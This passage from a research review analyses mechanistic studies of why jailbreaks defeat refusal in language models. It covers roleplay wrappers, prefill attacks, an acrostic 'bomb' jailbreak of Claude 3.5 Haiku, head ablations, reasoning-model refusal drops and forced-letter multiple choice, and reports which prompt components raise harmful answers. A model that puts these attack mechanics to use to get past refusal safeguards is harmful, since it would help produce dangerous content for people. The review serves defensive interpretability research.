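Here aₖ is the attention to the token, vₖ is what the head copies from it along the traced direction, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the head's score on harmless requests. The words of the harmful request contributed about the same to suppressed and strengthened heads. The median contribution of the attack's own words was about −1.5 to the suppressed heads and +1.5 to the strengthened ones. Yin and colleagues conclude that the attack's words drive the suppression.

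The attack's words can have a negative contribution even when what they supply along the direction is positive. Suppose μ is 2 and σ is 1, and the attack's words take 75% of the attention and supply 0.5. Their contribution is 0.75 × (0.5 − 2), or about −1.1, because they supply less than average while taking most of the attention. The result therefore fits two mechanisms: the attack's words could supply a negative amount along the direction, or they could draw attention away from the request, as Arditi and colleagues proposed. Reporting aₖ and vₖ separately would distinguish them.

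### What the surviving signals rule out

Yin and colleagues found that the middle layers keep much of their activity along the refusal direction when an attack succeeds. Under attack, the average absolute activation of the heads in those layers was 56% of its level for plain requests in Llama-2-7B, 72% in Llama-3-8B and 89% in Llama-3-70B. Suppressing the strengthened heads as well reduced the remaining activation by 14–18%.

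Absolute size ignores sign, so a head pushing against refusal counts as much as one pushing toward it. The paper's heatmaps show positive activity remaining in the middle layers, so some of the original signal seems to survive. A detector built on such activity also recognised harmful prompts well in attack benchmarks. With Gemma-2-2B, it scored 0.976 out of 1 on a benchmark where the model's own refusals scored 0.270. However, the Llama-3-8B version flagged 58% of a set of difficult harmless prompts as harmful, so the activity doesn't reliably indicate harm.

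These results count against a simple version of the suppression theory, in which an attack removes everything that would lead to refusal. A narrower version may still be true, in which an attack needs to weaken the signal only in certain heads, or only enough to stop later components from producing a refusal. Arditi and colleagues' measurement also fits this version, because they took it at the last token before the answer, after the suffix had changed what reached that position.

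The narrower version of the theory is harder to refute, because when part of the signal survives a successful attack, a defender can say that part didn't matter. To make this version testable, researchers have to specify beforehand which heads matter and how far their activity must fall. They also need to find out whether the model uses the activity that survives. Yin and colleagues suppressed the strengthened heads during attacks, but they measured only activations, and a change in behaviour would have been hard to see because the models were already complying. A better test would be to suppress those heads on plain harmful requests, where refusal should weaken if the heads contribute to it.

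## Testing the theory that the model recognises harm but does not act on it

Yin, Han and Li found attention heads in the middle layers that stay active along the refusal direction even when an attack succeeds. According to the disconnection theory, the model complies anyway because it still recognises the harm but this no longer leads to refusal. To test this, researchers have to measure recognition of harm separately from refusal, which they can't do with the usual refusal direction.

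### Harm and refusal at different tokens

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, compared two token positions in Llama-2-7B, Llama-3-8B and Qwen2-7B: the last token of the user's message and the last template token before the answer. They had noticed that deleting the template tokens after the message reduced Llama-3's refusals of harmful requests from 96% to 59%, and the other two models' from 98–100% to 81–85%. Much of the refusal signal therefore seems to form while the model reads those few tokens.

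At each position, they averaged the states for refused harmful requests and for answered harmless ones. Then they took the exceptions, harmful requests that the model answered and harmless ones that it refused, and calculated which average each state resembled more:

s = cos(x, refused harmful average) − cos(x, answered harmless average)

At the end of the message, the hidden states of the exceptions (harmful requests the model answered and harmless ones it refused) mostly resembled those of requests that matched them in harmfulness. At the last template token, they resembled those of requests that got the same response, though in Llama-2 only in the later layers. The refused harmless questions came from XSTest, as did some of the answered questions in the harmless average, so a shared style could explain part of the grouping at the end of the message. It can't explain why the same questions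 resemble refused harmful requests a few tokens later.

Subtracting the averages at the end of the message gives a harmfulness direction, and subtracting them at the last template token gives a refusal direction. In Llama-2, the two had a cosine similarity of only about 0.1. Adding either one could make a model refuse harmless requests. In Llama-3, adding the harmfulness direction at the best layer led to 94% refusals, and adding the refusal direction led to 100%. The harmfulness direction worked much less well in the other two models.

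Both directions can produce refusals, so Zhao and colleagues needed a task in which the two directions would have opposite effects. They followed each request with a question about whether it could cause harm, and told the model to answer "Certainly" if so and "No" otherwise. A model that judges a request harmful therefore has to give an agreeable answer.

| Request | Change to the states | Answer before | Answer after |
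|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | Add the harmfulness direction | No | Shifts to Certainly |
| Harmless | Add the refusal direction | No | Mostly stays No |
| Harmful | Subtract the harmfulness direction | Certainly | Shifts to No |
| Harmful | Subtract the refusal direction | Certainly | Mostly stays Certainly |

The harmfulness results are good evidence that the direction affects the model's judgement of harm. They also meet the condition in Ayonrinde and Jaburi's definition of representation that inserting the pattern should make the model misjudge a harmless request.

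The refusal results are more ambiguous because "No" is also a word used to refuse. If the refusal direction made a request seem more harmful and also promoted words like "No", the first effect would make the answer "No" less likely and the second would make it more likely, so the answer might not change. Neutral answer words, such as two arbitrary letters, would remove this ambiguity.

### Which attacks leave the harm signal in place

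Zhao and colleagues then used the harm score as a detector. They averaged s at the end of the message over all layers and classified a prompt as harmful if the average was above zero. The table gives the share of successful jailbreaks that the detector still classified as harmful.

| Successful attack | Llama-2 | Llama-3 | Qwen2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimised suffix | 100% | 91% | 100% |
| Handwritten-style template around the request | 100% | 100% | 54% |
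| Persuasive rewriting of the request | 42% | 65% | 75% |

The suffix results fit the disconnection theory best. The paper defines the user's message to include the suffix, so the measured token comes after the suffix, where the attack could have changed the model's state. The surviving harm score is therefore informative, unlike one measured before the attack begins.

In Llama-2, however, the disconnection theory fails for most of the successful persuasive prompts, because they fell on the harmless side. Llama Guard 3, a separate model trained to detect unsafe prompts, flagged at most 18% of the persuasive prompts that had worked on any of the three models. The rewriting may have hidden the harm or removed some of it.

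Checking whether the score is above zero is also a weak test, because the theory predicts that the harm signal stays near its level for the plain request. If an attack lowered the score from 0.30 to 0.02, the detector would still count the prompt as harmful. Zero is only the default threshold, and Zhao and colleagues say the best one may differ.

In their fine-tuning experiment, training on up to 400 harmful examples made a model comply with harmful requests but barely changed its harm score. Kabir and Tiganj's fine-tuned models, by contrast, did badly when asked whether requests broke a policy. The studies used different models and training, but the harm score might reflect an internal separation between harmful and harmless requests that a fine-tuned model can no longer use, even to answer a question about harm.

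Zhao and colleagues call their result an existence proof. They leave open how information passes from the end of the message to the template tokens, which is the step the disconnection theory is about.

### How roleplay changes the two signals

The most detailed test so far comes from Chowdhury and colleagues, who studied four roleplay wrappers in four models. They wrote a harmless counterpart for each harmful request, with the same topic, grammatical form and requested output. At both the request and the assistant-start tokens, they subtracted the average harmless state from the average harmful one. Writing r for this difference without roleplay and d for the difference with it, their score is:

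share kept = (d · r) / (r · r)

If r is (4, 0) and d is (1, 1), the share kept is 4/16, or 0.25. The difference has shrunk from a length of 4 to about 1.4 and turned by 45 degrees. Subtracting the harmless state removes any shift that roleplay causes in both kinds of request.

They sorted the requests by whether the wrapper reversed the model's refusal. These are the scores on the AdvBench benchmark, averaged over the last quarter of the layers:

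| Position | Refusal | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request | Reversed | 0.803 | 0.802 | 0.746 |
| Request | Held | 0.834 | 0.739 | 0.735 |
| Assistant-start | Reversed | 0.141 | 0.114 | 0.094 |
| Assistant-start | Held | 0.297 | 0.263 | 0.303 |

Results on a second benchmark, HarmBench, were similar. Qwen3-14B also kept much more of the difference at the request (0.756) than at the assistant-start tokens (0.067). However, it never refused a wrapped request, so it has no "held" group. Gemma's result is especially useful because its plain and wrapped prompts differed only in the wrapper.

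The disconnection theory predicts this pattern, but most of the loss at the assistant-start tokens occurred even when the model went on to refuse. A model can evidently refuse with about 30% of the original difference. A further fall to about 10% accompanies compliance, but this isn't a fixed threshold. Llama complied with requests that averaged 0.26 under a wrapper about historical cases, yet refused requests that averaged 0.15 under a military one. The second average comes from only five requests, because wrappers that work well leave few refusals to study. Chowdhury and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison with a common reference and without the smallest groups, and the gap between reversed and held refusals remained.

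The high scores at the request also do not by themselves show that the model still registers harm. The harmful and harmless versions contain different words there, so their states would differ even if it did not. The assistant-start tokens are identical in both versions, so any difference in their states must come from earlier tokens through attention. The scores at the request are still some evidence, because the persona and the scenario come before the request and could have changed the states there.

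### Editing the assistant-start states

To test whether the lost difference affects refusal, Chowdhury and colleagues added it back to the assistant-start states of wrapped harmful requests. With the best settings, refusal reached 100% under every AdvBench wrapper in Llama. In Qwen3, the same method raised refusal by 99 to 100 percentage points under two wrappers but by 0.2 points under the military one.

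They also removed the original difference from plain harmful requests, and up to 97% of the answers were no longer refusals. However, the best results in both experiments came from strengths of 1.5 to 3, which push the signal past its plain-request level or reverse it. Both experiments also computed and tested the directions on the same requests. The results show that these states can control refusal, but not that roleplay works by changing them.

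The later experiments examined the wrapper's parts. Chowdhury and colleagues divided each wrapper into a persona, a scenario and a set of task instructions after the request, and tested all eight combinations. Averaged over Llama, Gemma and Qwen2.5, the results were:

| Parts present | Harmful answers | Refusals |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.9% | 78.0% |
| Persona | 17.7% | 73.3% |
| Scenario | 19.3% | 64.0% |
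| Task instructions | 26.4% | 64.6% |
| Persona and scenario | 50.5% | 23.6% |
| Persona and task instructions | 50.9% | 40.3% |
| Scenario and task instructions | 65.8% | 23.7% |
| All three | 80.2% | 4.4% |

The scenario alone adds about 5 points of harmful answers, but it adds 39 when the task instructions are already there. An experiment that tested each part alone would have missed most of its effect. (The judge marked about one answer in six as uncertain. The large effects survive even if all the uncertain and unclassified answers are relabelled in the least favourable way, but finer comparisons between them don't.)

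The team then used a quarter of the request pairs to choose which states to change, another quarter to check those choices and the remaining half to test them. Of the 258 test pairs, 230 had already appeared in earlier analyses that could have influenced where the team looked, which made the test less independent. The team acknowledges this and treats the test as a replication with fixed settings.

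One intervention left the scenario in the prompt but shifted the model's internal states at the start of the assistant's turn toward their average on prompts without the scenario. If this repaired a link from recognising harm to refusing, the model should refuse harmful requests and still answer harmless ones.

| Change in refusals (percentage points) | Llama | Gemma | Qwen2.5 | Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
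| Harmful requests | +59.2 | +74.6 | +36.1 | +13.9 |
| Harmless requests | +33.5 | +87.4 | +13.9 | +0.3 |

In Gemma, refusals of harmless requests rose even more than refusals of harmful ones. The edit seems to make that model more likely to refuse any request, which is consistent with all three theories. The edit was close to selective only in Qwen3, where its effect was small. The edit strengths were again high, at two to four times the average shift.

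The answers to harmless requests were also poor before any edit. Under the military wrapper without its persona, 82% of Gemma's were repetitive, incoherent or irrelevant. One of the two edits to Gemma made it refuse every harmless request, yet the share of responses that gave some useful help rose from 9% to 43%, because a refusal can include safe advice.

### Three heads with a large effect

Chowdhury and colleagues looked for the components behind these effects in Llama-3.1-8B, using a wrapper about a security exercise. They ran each request with the scenario and the task instructions, but replaced the outputs of three attention heads with those recorded for the same request without the scenario. Harmful answers fell by 56.2 percentage points (95% interval 49.6 to 62.6), and refusals rose by 62.8 points. Replacing the whole attention output of that layer cut harmful answers by only 37.2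 points, so other heads in the layer must have partly counteracted the effect of those three.

The reverse replacement had a smaller effect. When the researchers left the scenario out of the prompt but gave the three heads the outputs they produce when it is included, harmful answers rose by 20.5 points. The heads therefore contribute to the scenario's effect, but changing them doesn't reproduce all of it. The difference between the two replacements is expected if several components can each support refusal.

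As a control, replacing random groups of three heads from the same layer changed harmful answers by −37.2, +0.4 and +16.3 points. The group with the large drop happened to include one of the selected heads, and the paper leaves it out of its main charts but reports it in an appendix. The other two results still differ by 15.9 points, so replacing arbitrary heads isn't neutral.

Replacing the outputs of the selected heads changed refusals of harmless requests by only 0.4 points. The design made such a small change likely, so it is weak evidence that the replacement restores refusals selectively, which steering failed to do. Each request received outputs from its own run without the scenario, and the model nearly always answered harmless requests in those runs, so the recorded outputs had no refusal to restore. An experimenter could apply the control that undid Kwon's result by giving the heads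 in a harmful run the outputs from the matching harmless request. If the model still refused, the replacement outputs would be removing the scenario's influence without carrying any information about harm.

For the task instructions, replacing one MLP's output cut harmful answers by 33.3 points, and replacing three heads in a later layer cut them by 29.5. The reverse replacements raised them by 10.9 and 1.2 points.

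### The tests that found no pathway

Chowdhury and colleagues tried twice to explain what these components do. They first guessed that the three scenario heads respond to whether the prompt asks the model to carry out an activity or to analyse it. Llama refused all the sampled requests when told to carry out the activity, but gave harmful answers to 53–81% when told to analyse it. Moving the heads' outputs from "carry out" prompts into "analyse" prompts cut harmful answers by 44 to 59 points, which fits the guess. But moving them between two wordings of "analyse" also changed harmful answers, by −12.5 points in one case and +25 in another, so the heads respond to wording in some way that the distinction doesn't capture.

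The other attempt tested whether the MLP affects the answer through the later heads. If it does, holding those heads at their original outputs should weaken the effect of replacing the MLP. Doing so made no difference, while holding random heads fixed weakened the effect by 6.2 points, or two of the 32 requests in this test. Replacing the MLP and the heads together had a larger effect than replacing either alone (53.1 points, against 40.6 and 34.4), so they may act partly in parallel. Tests of other later modules did no better than controls, for either the scenario or the task instructions.

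The components may still depend on one another despite these failures. Tests on 32 requests could miss a modest dependence, and other components might compensate when some are held fixed. But the study does not demonstrate a route from the request to the refusal. It also leaves open whether the three heads act by restoring the difference between harmful and harmless requests at the assistant-start tokens. Measuring that difference again after replacing the heads would test this directly. If refusal returned while the difference stayed small, the heads would be restoring refusal in some other way.

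### Losing the refusal signal at the end of reasoning

Reasoning models write out a chain of thought before they answer, so the assistant-start tokens come long before the model decides what to tell the user. With reasoning on, Chowdhury and colleagues' wrappers got Qwen3-14B to give harmful answers to 92% of AdvBench requests, but measurements taken before the reasoning starts can't show what happened during it.

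In *Refusal Falls Off a Cliff*, Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025) trained a linear probe to separate refused harmful prompts from answered harmless ones, using last-layer states at the last token before the final answer. They then applied the probe to every token in the chain of thought. In reasoning models with weak safety training, the probe's refusal score rose as the model reasoned about a harmful request and levelled off at about the same height as in safer related models. It then dropped sharply over the last few tokens, which are the fixed template that closes the reasoning. Safer models showed little or no drop.

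The low scores at the bottom of this "cliff" are nearly guaranteed, because the probe learned to predict refusal from the state just before the answer and should score low there whenever the model is about to comply. The high scores during the reasoning are more informative, but the probe can't distinguish harm from refusal, since all its refused examples were harmful and all its answered ones harmless. The scores may also reflect what the model is writing at the time, such as a sentence about a request being illegal. Kwon's harm probe responded to the text at the measured position in this way.

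Yin, Leong and colleagues also cut the reasoning short and made the model answer immediately. The drop got smaller and the model refused more often. The reasoning therefore seems to contribute to compliance, though cutting it short also removes anything useful the model had worked out about how to answer.

To find the cause of the drop, they passed each attention head's output at the end of the reasoning through the probe. A small share of heads, mostly in deeper layers, lowered the probe's refusal score. Setting 10% of the heads to zero more than doubled the score, which is unsurprising because they had chosen heads that lowered it. Setting 3% of the heads to zero brought the attack success rate below 10%, which is better evidence because it measures the effect on answers. With no heads set to zero, the two models in the paper's main comparison, distilled from DeepSeek-R1, had attack success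 rates of 31–32% on the plain harmful requests in JailbreakBench and 19–38% on WildJailbreak, which adds disguised attacks.

The paper describes no control in which random heads were removed. Such a control is especially important here because the researchers counted harmful answers with a safety classifier and treated everything else as a refusal, so a damaged model that wrote nonsense would look safer. Damage was a real possibility, since they avoided removing more heads during full answers for fear that the text would become incoherent. Many of the answers were also to plain harmful requests that the models had never learned to refuse reliably, and answering those isn't a jailbreak in the usual sense.

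The paper's repair method adds little evidence for the mechanism. Training on the 700 examples with the largest drop cut attack success to 3–6%, close to the 1–2.5% achieved with a full set of about 40,000. The published comparison has no run with 700 randomly chosen examples, so a small set chosen some other way might have worked almost as well.

The cliff fits the late suppression theory at least as well as the disconnection theory. It is a drop in a single signal at the end, and evidence for disconnection would need to include a separate harm signal that stays high while the refusal signal falls.

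### What would show that the link fails

Even if both are measured well, a high harm signal and a low refusal signal don't prove that the attack has broken the connection between them. The attack might leave the connection intact and lower the refusal signal in some other way. In the invented example below, both attacks produce a harm signal of 5 and a refusal signal of 1. Their results differ only when an experimenter raises the harm signal by 2.

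| | Plain request | Attack weakens the link | Attack lowers refusal by another route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal signal when harm is 5 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Refusal signal when harm is 7 | 7 | 1.4 | 3 |
| Change in refusal per unit of harm | 1 | 0.2 | 1 |

The last row measures the link. The disconnection theory predicts that an attack weakens it. Researchers could test this with the tools Zhao and colleagues already have, by adding the harmfulness direction at the request tokens, with and without the attack, and recording the refusal signal at the last template token. They would need to add the direction at several strengths, because a refusal signal already near its maximum can't rise much further even if the link is intact.

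Chowdhury and colleagues come closest to this test by swapping a harmful request for a harmless one instead of adding a direction. A fixed push against refusal would lower both states equally and leave their difference unchanged, so the small difference they found counts against that explanation. But roleplay prompts are long, and they may weaken all the information that reaches the assistant-start tokens from the request, including its topic. A useful control would compare pairs of harmless requests on different topics. If the difference between topics shrank as much as the difference between harmful and harmless requests, the attack would be weakening information about the request in general, not just about its harmfulness.

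A researcher would then have to find the route and test the effects of both blocking and restoring it. Blocking it on a plain harmful request should make the model comply while the harm signal at the request stays high. Restoring it during an attack should make the model refuse harmful requests again but still answer harmless ones. Restoring it with information from a harmless request should have no effect.

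## Testing the theory that the pull to continue outweighs refusal

The continuation theory holds that a model can recognize a request as harmful, produce an undiminished refusal signal, and still comply, because the text already written raises the score of a complying token more than the refusal signal raises the score of a refusing one. Pretraining taught the model to continue text, so it tends to continue an answer that has begun to comply.

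### A difference in the first few tokens

The behavioural evidence behind this theory came first. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024), Qi, Panda and colleagues argued that safety training is shallow, meaning that it mostly changes the first few tokens of an answer. To measure this, an experimenter can give a safety-trained model and its base model (the version before fine-tuning) the same request and the same answer so far, and compare their predictions for each next token:

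Dₜ = KL( p_trained(next token | request, y₁ … yₜ₋₁) ‖ p_base(next token | request, y₁ … yₜ₋₁) )

If y is a harmful answer, a shallow model's D is large at the opening and then falls close to zero. It is large at the opening because the model gives a high probability to an apology there and the base model doesn't. *ShallowDefend* (2026) restates the finding in these terms and adds that prefill attacks exploit this concentration of D at the opening.

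So once an answer is past its opening, the trained model predicts much the same words as a model that never learned to refuse. But two models can make the same prediction from different internal states, so a D near zero doesn't show whether the refusal signal has disappeared or is still present but outweighed by the pull to continue.

Some information about harm does persist further into the answer. In *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025), Zhang, Estornell and colleagues reinserted the assistant-start tokens partway through an answer and applied linear probes to the model's hidden states at those tokens. The further the answer had run, the more easily the probes separated harmful from harmless cases. The signal at the last ordinary token of the answer was much weaker. A long harmful answer also contains more harmful words for attention heads to pick up, so better separation needn't mean that the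 model's own assessment of harm has improved. Still, the information seems to be available in the middle of an answer, although it shows up clearly only when the tokens that normally mark the start of an answer are inserted again.

Training can move the point at which a model decides how to answer. The model in *ShallowDefend* is trained to write an assessment of the request and then a decision token that governs the rest of the answer. Throughout the assessment, its predictions differ from those of the model without this training, most of all near the decision. After the decision, the two models' predictions converge again.

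### A jailbreak that lasted one sentence

In 2025, Anthropic researchers traced one jailbreak of their model Claude 3.5 Haiku. The prompt hid the word "bomb" in the first letters of a harmless phrase and included instructions to put the letters together and immediately explain how to make a bomb. Haiku wrote the word, then one full sentence of instructions, and then refused, starting with "However". The researchers built attribution graphs for several tokens of this answer and compared them with a graph of Haiku's refusal when asked directly.

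On the plain request, features for bombs combine with the word "make" to activate features for making a bomb. These activate features for harmful requests, which promote "I", the usual first word of Haiku's refusals. The graph for the disguised request contains no such chain. Separate groups of features each extract one letter and raise the scores of outputs containing it, but nothing combines the letters into the idea of a bomb before the model writes the word.

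None of the three theories explains this beginning, because each requires a harm signal that is weakened, disconnected or outweighed, and here the signal was absent. Mismatched generalisation, the failure that Wei and colleagues described, fits better.

Haiku still didn't refuse after writing the word. Two features related to harmful requests or refusals were active, but only at about 30% and 10% of their levels on the plain request. The researchers suspected that the model had represented the bomb and the request for instructions separately and had not combined them. They tested this by activating a feature for making a bomb at that word, at ten times the level it reached later in the answer. Features for harmful requests then became active, and the model could refuse immediately. For comparison, they also activated features that respond to bombs more generally. These did not make refusal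 the most likely outcome at any strength, and raised its probability from almost nothing to at most 6%.

A few words later, after the model had restated the request in its own answer, the features for making a bomb reached about 80% of their plain-request level. The continuation theory fits well from here on. The model gave "I" a probability of about 5% at this point, and when the researchers sampled continuations from slightly further on, about 30% still backed out of giving the instructions. Once the model had named a first ingredient, the researchers tried different plausible next words, and it nearly always kept listing until a comma or the end of the sentence.

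In the graph for "However", features for harmful requests combine with features that mark a new sentence. When the researchers set the new-sentence features to zero and froze the attention weights, Haiku mostly stopped writing "However" and refused directly. When they let the attention weights change as well, it continued to comply. A sentence boundary therefore seems to help refusal mainly by changing where the heads attend, which the graphs don't show. Asking for an answer without punctuation made the jailbreak somewhat more effective, which also suggests that sentence boundaries help refusal.

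The same pull can keep a refusal going. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) describes a failed jailbreak attempt on Haiku that spelled out the word "bomb" letter by letter. When the researchers changed the question to how to *detect* a bomb, the model still refused, declining to give advice about creating explosives, which the question hadn't mentioned. In the graph, "creating" traced back to the concept of a bomb and to refusal features. Having started a refusal, the model completed the sentence with something it would refuse. Suppressing the refusal features changed the end of the sentence to "bomb detection", the actual topic.

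That intervention set the features to minus ten times their original level, far outside anything a prompt would produce. It therefore shows that the features can change the sentence, but not how much they normally contribute to it. The graph also didn't explain why the model refused, because most of the input to the harmful-request features came from error nodes. Anthropic asks readers to treat the result like preliminary work shown at a lab meeting. Each trace covers a single prompt in a model whose weights are private, so outsiders can't repeat either one.

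### Cutting an answer off from its forced opening

Prefill attacks isolate the pull to continue much better, because the request is in plain words and the attacker writes the start of the answer. That start comes after the request, so it can't change the model's internal states over the request.

Kwon reports that his harm probe gave an average score of 0.975 to the requests that Qwen2.5-1.5B answered under attack and 0.966 to those it refused without the attack. These averages were bound to be close, because the model refused all 100 requests without the attack and answered 97 of the same requests under it, and Kwon applied the probe before the forced opening. The result is still useful because it shows that the probe scored these requests far higher than harmless ones, which averaged 0.055.

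The forced opening reduced refusals to 5% or less in all four of Kwon's small models. Unlike Haiku, these models rarely switched to refusing partway through an answer. Kwon read 48 answers that Qwen2.5-1.5B had not refused to give, each up to 200 tokens long, and found harmful content in 45. Refusals remained more common in two larger models, falling from 98% to 24% in Qwen2.5-7B and from 100% to 15% in the 14-billion-parameter Phi-3-medium.

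If harm and continuation compete, the strength of each should affect the outcome. To test the effect of harm, Kwon used a weaker opening, after which the model refused 41 of 70 requests. His harm probe predicted which ones with an AUC of 0.63 to 0.72, depending on the layer, while the length of the request and its number of alarming words predicted no better than chance. To test the effect of continuation, he added the harm direction to answers with different openings. The model refused 86% of requests after a one-word opening, but only 6–12% after a long one that promised detailed instructions. These figures would be easier to interpret alongside the refusal rates before he added the direction, since the model refused anywhere from 0% to 37% of requests with the openings he tried elsewhere.

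Kwon tested the pull most directly by stopping early answer tokens from attending to the forced opening. This raised refusals from 3% to 24%, while an equal cut elsewhere, used as a control, led to 1% refusals. The 95% confidence interval for the difference between the two cuts is 12 to 30 percentage points, and Kwon had registered the test and its possible interpretations in advance. In Phi-3-mini, the cut led to 25% refusals and the control to 1%. Halving the attention instead of removing it had no effect, so a weakened link to the opening was enough for the model to keep answering.

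The cut reduced harmful content more than it restored refusal. An automated check found harmful instructions in 51% of answers under attack, 18% with the early cut and 50% with the control. Cutting the links throughout the answer lowered this to 3%, but the model refused only 29% of the requests. About two thirds of the answers were then neither refusals nor harmful instructions, though the check misses some harmful prose. If the pull of the opening had been overriding an otherwise intact refusal, more of these answers should have become refusals.

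Shifting the early part of the answer toward the model's own refusing state worked much better, producing 74% refusals compared with 0% for a random vector. Shifting only the first position produced 13%, and shifting every position produced 78%. In Phi-3-mini, the shift produced 69% refusals, compared with 2% for a random vector.

The refusing states came from positions where the model was already writing a refusal, so adding them may put the model partway into a new refusal rather than restore a suppressed one. The model's tendency to continue what it has started would then favour refusal, as it did in the failed attempt on Haiku. In that case, the experiment would show how strongly an early state determines whether the model goes on to comply or refuse. The model also wrote only 18 tokens in these runs, too few to show whether it would have kept refusing.

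### The same cut in a model without safety training

The result of the attention cut has two possible explanations. The forced opening may suppress a safety mechanism, or the answer may depend on the opening only because text depends on the words before it. To distinguish these, Kwon repeated the cut in base models, which have no safety training and therefore no refusal to suppress. If the attack works mainly by suppressing a safety mechanism, the cut should reduce harmful content much less in base models than in safety-trained ones.

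The table shows the percentage of answers with harmful instructions.

| | Qwen2.5-1.5B, trained | Qwen2.5-1.5B, base | Qwen2.5-7B, trained | Qwen2.5-7B, base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack alone | 51 | 64 | 16 | 68 |
| Early tokens cut off from the opening | 18 | 25 | 0 | 30 |
| Equal attention cut elsewhere | 50 | 64 | 23 | 66 |
| Later tokens cut off from the opening | 53 | 61 | 4 | 68 |

The early cut lowered harmful content by 39 points in the small base model and by 33 in its trained counterpart. The forced opening therefore seems to influence the answer mostly through ordinary text continuation. Safety training mainly affects what the model writes once that influence is removed. The trained model sometimes refuses, while the base model's text deteriorates.

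Kwon found a similar result for the MLPs. In the base model, removing the average change that the forced opening causes in the early MLP outputs cut harmful content from 68% to 48%. Removing a random vector instead caused only a small drop.

To look for a part specific to safety training, he measured where the probability went when the cut made the complying token less likely:

share going to refusal = (gain of the refusing tokens) / (loss of the complying token)

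The share was 0.24 in the trained model and 0.03 in the base model, so safety training adds some pull toward refusal. Kwon describes it as about eight times stronger, but much of that ratio comes from the complying token losing less probability in the trained model (5.6 percentage points, compared with 17 in the base model). Refusal gained about 1.3 points in the trained model and 0.5 in the base model. By either measure, the part specific to safety training is small. Kwon also says that the measurement can't distinguish a mechanism that the attack had been suppressing from a default that the model falls into when the opening has less influence.

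The base-model control shows that the dependence on the opening exists without safety training, but it doesn't rule out that the opening also suppresses refusal in the trained model. If the opening did both, the cut would reduce harmful content in much the same way. The control for the cut also matches the amount of attention but not its importance. The forced opening comes immediately before the answer, so blocking attention to it might derail any sentence. Cutting a harmless answer off from a harmless opening, and checking whether the answer still makes sense, would show how much of the effect is damage of this kind. The formats also differed, since the base models continued raw text and the trained ones used a chat template.

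The results for the trained 7B model are less clear. The early cut didn't increase refusals, which fell from 24% to 20%. Kwon says the effect on content still depends on the early part of the answer, but cutting off the later tokens reduced harmful content almost as much, to 4%.

One independent researcher did all of this work. He ran the base-model control only in the Qwen family and the full set of interventions only on Qwen2.5-1.5B and Phi-3-mini. For these small models, though, his results are the best available evidence that a jailbreak can succeed mainly because of the pull to continue.

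### Heads that favour continuing and heads that favour refusing

Kwon cut connections in every head at once. In *The Struggle Between Continuation and Refusal*, Deng, Yang and colleagues looked for individual heads that promote continuation or refusal in Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They compared two prompts that contain the same harmful request followed by the same agreeable opening. In one prompt, the opening is part of the user's message, and the models usually refuse. In the other, it comes after the marker that ends the user's turn, which makes it a prefill, and attacks succeed far more often. Because the words are the same, any difference in the models' behavior must come from the opening's position relative to the marker.

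They swapped one head's output at a time between the two runs and scored the head by

Δ = KL(P_clean ‖ P_jailbreak) − KL(P_clean ‖ P_patched)

As printed, the method puts the jailbreak output into the clean run. A head with no effect would then leave the clean prediction unchanged and get the highest possible score. The formula makes sense for the reverse patch, which puts the clean output into the jailbreak run. The researchers seem to have done this, since only a few heads stand out in the published map.

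Deng and colleagues then set the ten highest-scoring heads to zero, one by one, during attacks. They called a head a safety head if attacks succeeded more often without it and a continuation head if they succeeded less often. The table shows attack success rates for Llama-2 on three sets of harmful requests, after changes to three heads of each kind.

| Change to the model | AdvBench | JailbreakBench | MaliciousInstruct |
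|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.0% | 26.0% | 58.0% |
| Safety heads removed | 34.0% | 38.0% | 75.0% |
| Continuation heads removed | 11.2% | 20.0% | 44.0% |
| Random heads removed | 15.6% | 25.0% | 58.0% |
| Safety heads amplified | 4.4% | 16.0% | 16.0% |
| Continuation heads amplified | 64.2% | 63.0% | 92.0% |

The same test defined the two groups, so it also determined the direction of the removal results. The random heads are still a useful control because they show that removing three heads normally has almost no effect.

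After experimenters removed the continuation heads, attacks still succeeded at 70–77% of their original rate, so most of the attack's effect must run through other parts of the model or through backup components. Amplifying the heads had a much larger effect, but this shows what they can do when experimenters activate them more strongly than the attack does.

The label "continuation head" is also an interpretation. Removing a head could lower attack success because the head promotes continuing the text, because it weakens the safety heads, or because it does something else that a compliant answer needs. The theory predicts that removing the heads restores refusal without strengthening the refusal signal, but the study didn't measure that signal. It also didn't remove the heads while the model was continuing harmless text, which would show whether they drive continuation in general.

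Kwon's apparently conflicting finding, that no single head in Qwen2.5-1.5B was necessary for refusal, came from removing heads on plain requests. The model refused these almost without exception, so a modest weakening of refusal would not have shown. Deng and colleagues removed heads under attack, when some requests were close to the boundary between refusal and compliance and a small effect could change the outcome. Removing a single safety head under those conditions raised attack success on AdvBench from 16% to 20.8%.

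They also varied the strength of the safety heads and asked the models whether each request was illegal or harmful, allowing only "yes" or "no" as answers. Removing these heads from Llama-2 reduced the share of harmful requests it identified from 89.0% to 51.5%. In Qwen2.5, removing them left the share at 97.1%, while strongly amplifying them reduced it to 44.6%. Deng and colleagues conclude that the heads recognise harm in Llama-2 and carry out refusals in Qwen2.5.

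The Llama-2 result supports that reading. The Qwen2.5 result has another possible explanation, because strong amplification may have damaged the answers, and a garbled answer doesn't count as identifying harm. The harmless requests can't rule this out, because the model shouldn't flag those even when its answers are intact. The answer "no" is ambiguous too, as it was in Zhao and colleagues' version of the test, because it can also be a refusal.

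### When the answer has to be a single letter

A multiple-choice format, like a forced opening, can commit a model to a form of answer. In *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues used WMDP, a benchmark of 3,668 multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. They removed the answer options to make open-ended versions. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B refused some of these, but almost never refused the same questions in multiple-choice form. The format meets the definition of a jailbreak, although nobody designed it as an attack.

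The refusals stopped because of the instruction to give only a letter, not because the prompt listed options. The researchers took 154 questions that Llama refused in most open-ended runs and answered correctly as multiple choice. The probability of the token "I" is a good proxy for refusal here, because "I" opened 99.5% of Llama's refusals and 1.7% of its other answers. With the options in the prompt but no instruction to give only a letter, this probability was about 0.5. Adding the instruction lowered it to about 0.05. The effect was similar whether the instruction was in the system message or the user's turn, and across three wordings.

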